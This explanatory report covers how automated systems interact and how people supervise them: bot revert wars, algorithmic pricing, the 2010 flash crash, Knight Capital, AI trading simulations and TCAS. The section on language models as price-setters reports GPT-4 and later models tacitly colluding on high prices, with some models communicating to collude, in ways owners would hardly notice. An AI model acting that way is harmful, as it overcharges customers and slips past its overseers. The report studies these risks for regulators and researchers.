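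They are probably right about most of the reverts, though their percentages don't apply exactly to the earlier study. Their data include 2013, when a single approved bot removed 146,614 links that a new central database had made redundant, which increased the share of harmless reverts. But Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and they believed the conflict ended when the database took over that work.

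The real conflicts show more about supervision. On Wikipedia, a bot called Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them. They went back and forth 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Wikipedia publishes every edit and any administrator can block a bot, but nobody looked, perhaps because the harm was trivial.

In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II damage references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II damaged them again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. A supervisor who read only CyberBot II's edit summaries would have seen "Rescuing 1 sources" each time. To find the damage, she would have needed to compare the text before and after an edit. Several Wikipedians noticed the damage and told the bot's developer, who quickly switched it off and fixed it.

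An alarm for every revert between bots would have been nearly useless, because only 0.5% of those reverts were real conflicts. An alarm for two bots repeatedly reverting each other on the same page within a few days would have caught CyberBot II but missed Mathbot, whose exchanges with FrescoBot were weeks apart.

### When many systems respond in the same way

Identical responses cause trouble when their effects add up. Xqbot, DarknessBot and several other bots ran the same code for repairing links, but this did no harm because once one bot had repaired a link, the others had nothing left to do.

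Suppose forty supermarkets use the same stock program, and each normally orders 100 cartons of milk a day from one wholesaler. When hot weather is forecast, every copy of the program doubles its order. The wholesaler, which has 5,000 cartons, receives orders for 8,000. Its pricing program raises the price sharply, and many shops run short anyway. This can happen without feedback between the stock programs, because they are all responding to the same forecast. Similarly, trading programs that all sell on the same signal can make a share price fall sharply.

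Having a manager review the order at each shop would not help much, because each would see a sensible order before a hot weekend and approve it. The wholesaler could see the problem, but only after adding up the orders.

Testing the program in each shop separately wouldn't reveal the danger either. Suppose a stock program misreads the forecast on one day in a hundred. If the forty shops use forty unrelated programs, the wholesaler receives about forty wrong orders in a hundred days, spread out enough for it to absorb them. If all the shops use the same program, it receives no wrong orders for ninety-nine days and forty on the hundredth. A manager who checks her own shop's records will find an error rate of 1% in both cases.

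*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes a more deliberate version, in which competing firms buy the same pricing software and it draws on data from all of them. The software can then coordinate their prices as the organiser of a cartel would. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than twenty lawsuits in the United States over RealPage, which makes pricing software for blocks of flats. They alleged that owners used the software to coordinate on higher rents, but sharing software does not by itself show that anyone intended to fix prices.

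### Programs that learn not to compete

The book sellers' rules were fixed, but a program that learns can change its rule in response to a rival that is doing the same. Its owner may not know what rule it now follows.

Economists have studied this most closely in pricing. Two competing shops would both earn more if both kept their prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. Collusion keeps both shops' prices high, at their customers' expense. It lasts if each shop expects to lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cutting its price. Human cartels usually have to talk to arrange this, and competition authorities mainly look for evidence that they did.

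*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could reach collusive prices without communicating. Its simulated market had two sellers, each run by a simple learning program of a type called Q-learning. The product cost 1 to make. If the sellers competed only once, each would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

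Each program kept a table with one entry for every combination of the last two prices, its own and its rival's, and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, this made 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry was an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, the program revised the entry it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

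The number α (0.15 in the main experiment) determines how far one result shifts the estimate, and δ (0.95) is the weight given to the future. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

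profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0% under full competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It was 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of trained programs and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the other program typically cut its own price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers gave the programs no memory, or made them ignore the future, prices stayed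 close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to retaliate, and that the retaliation kept prices up.

### How realistic are the simulations?

The most damaging objection is that the programs take too long to settle down. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods, or about eight years with a new price every five minutes. During that time the owner would lose money on many random prices.

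Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that a firm could first train its program in a simulation. Their own results limit how much simulation would help. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with a particular rival. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but at five minutes a period, that could still take several months.

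The simulated market is also simple. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and to under 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. In the main experiments, the rivals used the same type of program with the same settings, which may make coordination easier than between programs from different makers. Some critics also say a competitor could exploit such a program. Calvano and colleagues found little opportunity for this once the programs had finished learning, but left open what might happen before then.

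An owner would have had difficulty seeing any of this. The code instructs the programs only to seek profit, and they leave "no trace whatever of concerted action". The retaliation is encoded somewhere in the 3,375 numbers, but it happens only after a price cut. Until then, a supervisor sees two steady prices and a healthy profit. The forced price cut revealed the retaliation. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain real pricing programs and test them in the same way, which they could never do with human managers.

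### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study examined the software's effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays.

The researchers first had to work out which stations used the software, because stations don't disclose it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. The team counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the middle of 2017.

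A station might also adopt the software because its local market was already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to approximate encouragement from headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions in any one town.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in places where none did. The team's 2020 draft had reported 28% for places with exactly two stations. A 40% increase in the margin raises the price by much less than 40%. If the margin were eight cents a litre, for example, the increase would add about three cents.

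One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations with no competitor should have gained as well. The stations' behaviour also supports this explanation. Where all competing stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

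The study cannot establish which mechanism was at work. Competing stations may have used different programs that learned to adjust to one another, or they may all have bought the same program. Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software to find out, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

German stations have to disclose their prices, but seeing every price in the market would probably not have helped a supervisor. She would have approved when her program immediately matched a competitor's price cut, because that looks like fierce competition. But if programs instantly match every cut, no station gains customers by cutting, and the cuts stop. The effect appeared only when researchers compared many stations over time. In any case, most firms that use the software let it run without human intervention, according to its developers.

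### Language models as price-setters

The objection about time does not apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they arrive already trained and take instructions in ordinary words. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same simulated market, where two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each could see up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, as well as notes it had written to itself. Neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

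The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to make long-run profit its top priority. One then repeated that it should do nothing to undermine profit, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. The other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. An owner could easily have written either version without thinking about collusion.

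To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the model's next price by about 0.04 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The models' notes about price wars evidently had some effect on the prices the models set.

It is less certain that the models were colluding in the sense that Calvano and colleagues established. When the competitor's price fell by ten cents, the model's next price fell by only about one cent with the first instructions and about a fifth of a cent with the second. These are responses to ordinary fluctuations rather than to a forced cut, but they look like weak retaliation. The models may mostly have been reluctant to start a price war, whatever their competitor would really have done, but customers pay too much in either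 case.

Both sellers also used the same model with the same instructions, so the result may have come partly from identical responses as well as from mutual adjustment. When Fish and colleagues gave the sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, though the one told about undercutting earned more than its rival.

Later tests have mostly strengthened the finding. In 2025, the researchers added an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make a price cut more tempting, but the average price hardly changed. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first instructions. It charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues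 also cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate did so to collude. Researchers have begun to look for remedies, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

All of these are simulations, and the market in Fish and colleagues' study is much simpler than a real one. But they report that several airlines and China's largest second-hand marketplace have already adopted pricing tools of this kind.

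A supervisor of such a model has more to read than the owner of a Q-learning program, because the model writes its plans in plain English. In the main experiment, 239 of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. Most of those sounded like ordinary business caution, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could erode profits. The supervisor could also ask the model directly. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

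When a pricing program stops competing, its owner sees profits rise, which is the goal she gave it. She therefore has little reason to look for a problem, and she could discover it only if she knew what the price would have been under competition. The owner of the milk program, by contrast, wants to hear about an absurd order because it costs her money.

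## Could people have stopped trading programs that reacted to one another?

Pricing programs that stop competing harm customers over months or years, but trading programs can do serious damage in minutes. Exchanges keep records that let investigators work out afterwards who did what, and two American failures are especially well documented. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs drove prices down together. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital traded out of control for 45 minutes. In both cases people had time to intervene, but they did not understand what was going wrong, and some of what they did made it worse.

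### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms use programs that trade within fractions of a second, and they hold each purchase only briefly. Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. A program that buys a share for $20.00 and sells it for $20.01 earns a cent. If the price falls before the program finds a buyer, it loses money, so it keeps its holdings small and sells quickly when they grow.

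The firm's staff choose the strategy and cap the program's holdings and losses, which puts them over the loop. They also watch the program on screens and can switch it off, so they are on the loop for the day's trading. They are out of the loop for any single trade because it finishes long before a person could react.

The programs respond to one another mainly through the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. When many buyers are waiting near the current price, a large sale hardly moves it, and traders call the market liquid. If the buyers cancel their offers, the same sale can push the price down much further.

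### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about the Greek government's debts. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract worth about $55,000 that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Gregg Berman, an official who worked on the investigation, said in a 2010 speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, that buy orders for about 100,000 contracts were waiting in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

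The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They reconstructed this sequence:

| New York time | What the programs did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund's program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | The fund's staff had set the pace at 9% of the previous minute's volume, with no limit on price or time |
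| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000; the price fell about 3% | The fund let its program run |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings; the price fell another 1.7% | Nobody had time to work out what was happening |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's program halted E-Mini trading for five seconds | Nobody had to approve the halt, because the exchange had set the rule beforehand |
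| 2:45:33 to about 3:00 | The E-Mini recovered, while hundreds of shares and funds collapsed and then rebounded | Staff at many firms cut back their trading or stopped it |
| After the close | | Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices |

The fund, which journalists later identified as the American fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect shares it owned against a further fall. Its 9% rule should make the program sell slowly when few others are trading, but it can also make the program sell faster when no new buyers have arrived, because a contract adds to the volume every time it changes hands. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500.

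The same fund had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time, its staff entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, they took about twenty minutes. Entering orders by hand had slowed the earlier sale, whether or not the staff intended it to.

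The steep part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, long enough for someone at the fund to cancel the order. But a supervisor who checked the program would have found it selling 9% of the volume, as instructed. To see the danger, she would have had to know that much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves, and she could not see who was behind each trade. A price limit set before the sale began would not have depended on her knowing this.

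### Why the five-second pause worked

By the time of the halt, buy orders for only about 1,000 contracts were left. The exchange's safeguard halts trading when the next trades would push the price too far too quickly. The halt lasted five seconds, which is a very long time for a trading program but too short for a person to investigate anything. Some of the selling pressure eased, new buy orders arrived, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold about half of its contracts during the recovery.

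The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though a single case can't prove that the price would have kept falling without it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke, presumably because traders would need time to read it.

The pause applied only to the E-Mini. Programs that trade on price differences between markets had already spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how they bought the cheap futures and sold shares. Many firms' systems had safeguards that stopped trading when prices moved too far, and staff then decided whether to restart.

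Those staff told SEC investigators in interviews over the summer that they had reached their limits on holdings and losses, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. They couldn't trade safely on faulty data, and many did not want to trade even if the prices were real. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only a few stocks.

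These were reasonable decisions for each firm. But when a market maker switches off its program, the market loses a buyer, so the price falls further and the remaining firms are more likely to reach their own limits. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying at the first price would have prevented the further fall. Some sellers found no real buyers. Their orders met offers of a cent a share, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price.

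The effect of a stop button therefore depends on who presses it. A firm that stops trading on its own protects itself but leaves fewer buyers and sellers in the market. If an exchange stops everyone at once, sellers don't lose buyers they still need, because the sellers have stopped too. Berman compared the firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see. He wanted trading in an individual share to pause for everyone at the same time, an approach the SEC had approved as a trial that June, about five weeks after the crash.

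### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff said that the fund's order set off the fall in a market that was already nervous. The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. These figures are correct but do little to settle whether the order set off the fall, because an order can do more harm when buyers are scarce than its share of the day's volume suggests.

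Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a more specific objection. It examined the fund's trades and found that the program had posted offers and waited for buyers, rather than selling to those already in the order book. Waiting puts less pressure on the price than selling at whatever price is available, but it still uses up buyers, and other programs can see the offers. Berman conceded that the fund's individual sales did not match every price move. He said the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread.

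The regulators compared the rapid trading among fast traders just before the pause to a game of hot potato. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and identified 16 high-frequency traders. An early version of the study concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The version published in 2017 found that they did not change how they traded when prices fell. If fast traders passed contracts around in the same way on quiet days, this hot-potato trading alone can't explain why prices collapsed on 6 May.

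The fast traders' small holdings can explain why they didn't prevent the collapse. At their peak, they held about 3,300 contracts, or 4% of what the fund wanted to sell. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, and anyone who took that volume as a sign of eager buyers would have been badly misled. In the stock market, Berman's team found that 17 fast-trading firms accounted for 40 to 50% of the value traded, about the same as on other days. These firms took about as much liquidity as they provided, and became net sellers as prices fell.

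Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. On 6 May he had used a program that kept large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade. For about two hours, these orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-Mini sell orders on the exchange. Other programs would have treated them as a sign that many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

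The CFTC said that he had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. That is plausible, but he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His case still shows how hard the market was to supervise. A person watching the order book would have seen the false orders but couldn't have told them from real ones, and the regulators' 2010 report doesn't mention them.

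Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have had a warning. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) proposed a measure of the imbalance between buying and selling, and reported that it was exceptionally high an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that the measure peaked only after the crash. An alarm based on it might therefore have gone off too late.

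### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. The SEC described Knight's failure in an October 2013 order that imposed a $12 million penalty. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs, the router, split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. Its code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the small orders had filled the large one. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

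At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If anyone had known that the emails mattered, staff would have had almost an hour and a half to prevent the incident.

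When the market opened, the eighth server received the reused signal and started Power Peg. It kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the large ones were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute while the router ran.

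Forty-five minutes is far longer than a person needs to switch off a program. Knight's staff had a screen that showed the firm's holdings, but it gave no alarm, showed no limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. They had no written plan for such an emergency, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight, and more orders set off Power Peg.

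Of the four human times, the time to notice was fairly short and the time to understand was long. Staff could have avoided most of the delay by disconnecting the router first and finding the cause later. That would have interrupted service to customers, which is a good reason to agree in advance who may disconnect it and when.

An automatic limit would have been much faster. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the router. Growing at their average rate, the holdings would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

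The other firms' programs played a smaller part here than in 2010. They took the opposite side of Knight's trades, and from their owners' point of view nothing was wrong. Knight's error affected others mainly by moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### Price jumps too fast for people

Some price movements end before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched records of American share trading from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden price changes. They counted a crash when a price moved down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events, or about fourteen per trading day.

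For comparison, Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in trouble. Price jumps became much more common as their duration fell below about a second, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. The researchers took this as evidence of a change from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines interact. In their model, such jumps occur when many programs have only a few strategies to choose from, so many of them use the same one.

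The count is strong evidence that nobody could have intervened during these jumps, but weaker evidence that programs were reacting to one another. One large order can use up the offers to buy at ten successive prices, and the record then shows ten falls in a row. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) traced many jumps in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* to a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of cases. A person may have decided to place that order.

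There is also good evidence that fast traders often steady prices. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that fast traders tended to trade against temporary pricing errors and in the direction of lasting changes. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined large, sudden price movements on Nasdaq and found that fast traders usually bought when others were selling heavily. But when several stocks moved sharply at the same time, other traders wanted more liquidity than the fast traders supplied. This fits what happened in 2010, when the firms' limits on holdings and losses applied just as the whole market was falling.

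A supervisor has no reason to turn off a program that steadies prices almost every day, but its record on those days is a poor guide to what it will do on the worst day.

### Are AI agents trading yet?

AI agents built on language models could become a new kind of trader, but they have done little real trading that can be studied. *Bank Full Monty*, by Evident, a company that tracks banks' use of AI, reports that agents do not yet trade or move customers' money by themselves at scale. It also reports that 40 of the 50 banks Evident tracks use OpenAI's technology for at least one purpose, so most of them already share a supplier. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that human traders, who have an obvious interest in the forecast, expected to keep their work for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue.

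Central banks are preparing to study the question in simulation. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the models interpret information, what makes their decisions similar, and whether they amplify one another's trades under stress. BIS also plans to test ways of changing the models' behaviour. The project was still under way when BIS last updated its description, and the report has not yet been published.

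### Simulated traders that learn to cooperate

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used simulations to examine whether the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found between simulated sellers could also arise between traders. Their programs used the same learning method, Q-learning. Each received information about what an asset was worth and had to decide how much of it to buy or sell. A trader that acts fully on this information moves the price, which leaves less profit for the others. All of them earn more if they all hold back, just as sellers all earn more if they all keep prices high.

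The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading without communicating or being told to cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the reason depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, a large price movement reliably showed that someone had traded too much, and the other programs responded by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot, some programs happened to lose money on early aggressive trades and then avoided such trades even when they would have been profitable, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, profits were not collusive. In the collusive cases, prices reflected less of what the traders knew, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

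In a second study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the programs could anticipate how their trades would affect later prices. The simulated market included investors who buy when prices rise. After good news, the programs bought together and pushed the price above the asset's real value. They then sold to those investors, and the price fell back. People who did this by agreement would be manipulating the market, but these programs had made no agreement that an investigator could find.

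Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in an experiment. The programs would probably behave the same way in a real market identical to the experimental one, but real markets have more kinds of trader, and some would look for ways to profit from a predictable rise and fall.

The type of AI also matters, so agents built on language models may not trade as Goldstein's programs did. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on panics resembling bank runs. They found that Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs. Language models were less prone to such runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways.

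### A model of AI wealth managers

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well even with naive traders, as long as they make different mistakes. Traders who run the same AI model may make the same ones. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated what could happen if AI agents managed the savings of millions of people in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026).

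In the simulation, each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks risk every day and trades at once. The agents follow rules that imitate language models. They trade 20 large American stocks, whose underlying movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to, when there are very many clients:

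effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The overlap between different companies' models, ρ, is 0.48. The chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model, H, is 0.66 at the market shares of September 2026. The result is about 2.0, and it would rise only to 3.5 even if hardly any two clients used the same company's model.

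Such similar views didn't increase market-wide selling in the simulation, because an agent that dislikes one stock usually sells it and buys another, which leaves the total invested in shares much the same. The large falls came from the automatic risk checks, which protected individual clients but all responded to the same market. When prices became volatile or losses passed a threshold, the checks made many agents hold fewer shares.

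Kohli found that, in the worst 1% of cases, the agents themselves made the index fall over five days by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were about one and a half to two times as large as those with older automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that would have missed the danger.

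Having people approve each sale might not help much because, as with the supermarkets' milk orders, each would look sensible by itself. The model also assumes that people talk to their agents more after a large price movement, so human attention helps cause the trades to happen at the same time.

Changing the timing worked better. Kohli varied the thresholds from client to client, spread each trade over five days, and capped the agents' total trading when it became unusually heavy. Together these measures reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Spreading clients among ten AI companies had no effect on these falls, but it did help when one company's model received false information. An error at a company with 80% of clients caused a fall of about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% at a company with 10%.

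Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The slower decline of 2008 ended slightly shallower because the agents sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached its lowest point.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Runs that appear to use the same settings give 1.41% in one part of the study and 1.95% in another. The model also has no rival traders who buy when the agents are forced to sell. Kohli assumed the agents' share of the market because data on their real trading do not yet exist at scale.

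## Do people or machines control collision warnings, flight controls and air defences?

Trading programs go wrong partly because each acts without information about what the others will do next. Since the early 1990s, airliners have carried computers that solve this problem. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their computers exchange messages and instruct one to climb and the other to descend. No person approves the choice, and the system has made flying much safer.

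### How two aircraft agree

The system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort for when they have failed to keep aircraft apart. A booklet by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, explains that each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio devices that report their altitude, and calculates how soon they will meet:

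time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 35 seconds. TCAS first calls out "traffic, traffic", so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units make sure that their advisories differ:

1. The unit that first detects a threat chooses a direction, such as up, and sends a message that restricts the other unit to down. It repeats the message every second.
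2. A unit that has received such a message chooses the opposite direction.
3. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

The last rule is arbitrary, but it works because it doesn't matter which aircraft climbs as long as the other one descends.

The pilots are in the loop because they normally fly the manoeuvre by hand, but the machines have chosen it. TCAS is designed on the assumption that the pilots will begin within five seconds. In its safety studies, the FAA estimated that TCAS would reduce near collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, although it would also cause a few. These benefits depend on each crew acting as the other aircraft's unit is programmed to assume.

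### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
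| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | A controller in Zurich tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS tells it to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |
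| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had a few seconds to choose between the two instructions and followed the controller, to whom the airline's manual gave the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

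The controller had less information than the automated systems. He was working alone at two screens because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his radar display, and he didn't know it was missing. The work had also cut his direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes ahead couldn't reach him. His display didn't show the instructions TCAS had issued to either crew. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

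The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either source would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on it. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended.

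Better radio discipline would not have reliably solved the problem. The TCAS units exchanged messages every second, but the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent because the copilot was away from his seat when the advisory came and the frequency was busy.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for airlines, adopted such a rule the following year. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that American pilots had always been trained this way. American controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it. Engineers also changed the TCAS software so that it can reverse its advisories when one crew disobeys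 and both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

The rule is meant to take a decision away from the controller on the ground. This is sensible because he can't see the instructions that the two aircraft's TCAS units have coordinated, and if only one crew follows them, the result can be worse than if neither did. Pilots can still refuse an instruction, and they need that right because TCAS doesn't account for mountains and can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

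### From one faulty sensor to the tail

TCAS instructs pilots, whereas the software at the centre of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents moved part of the aircraft by itself. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. The company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It worked as a short chain:

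1. A vane near the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS sent a command to the tail.
3. A motor tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down.

The aircraft had two vanes, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, so a single bad reading could pass through the whole chain.

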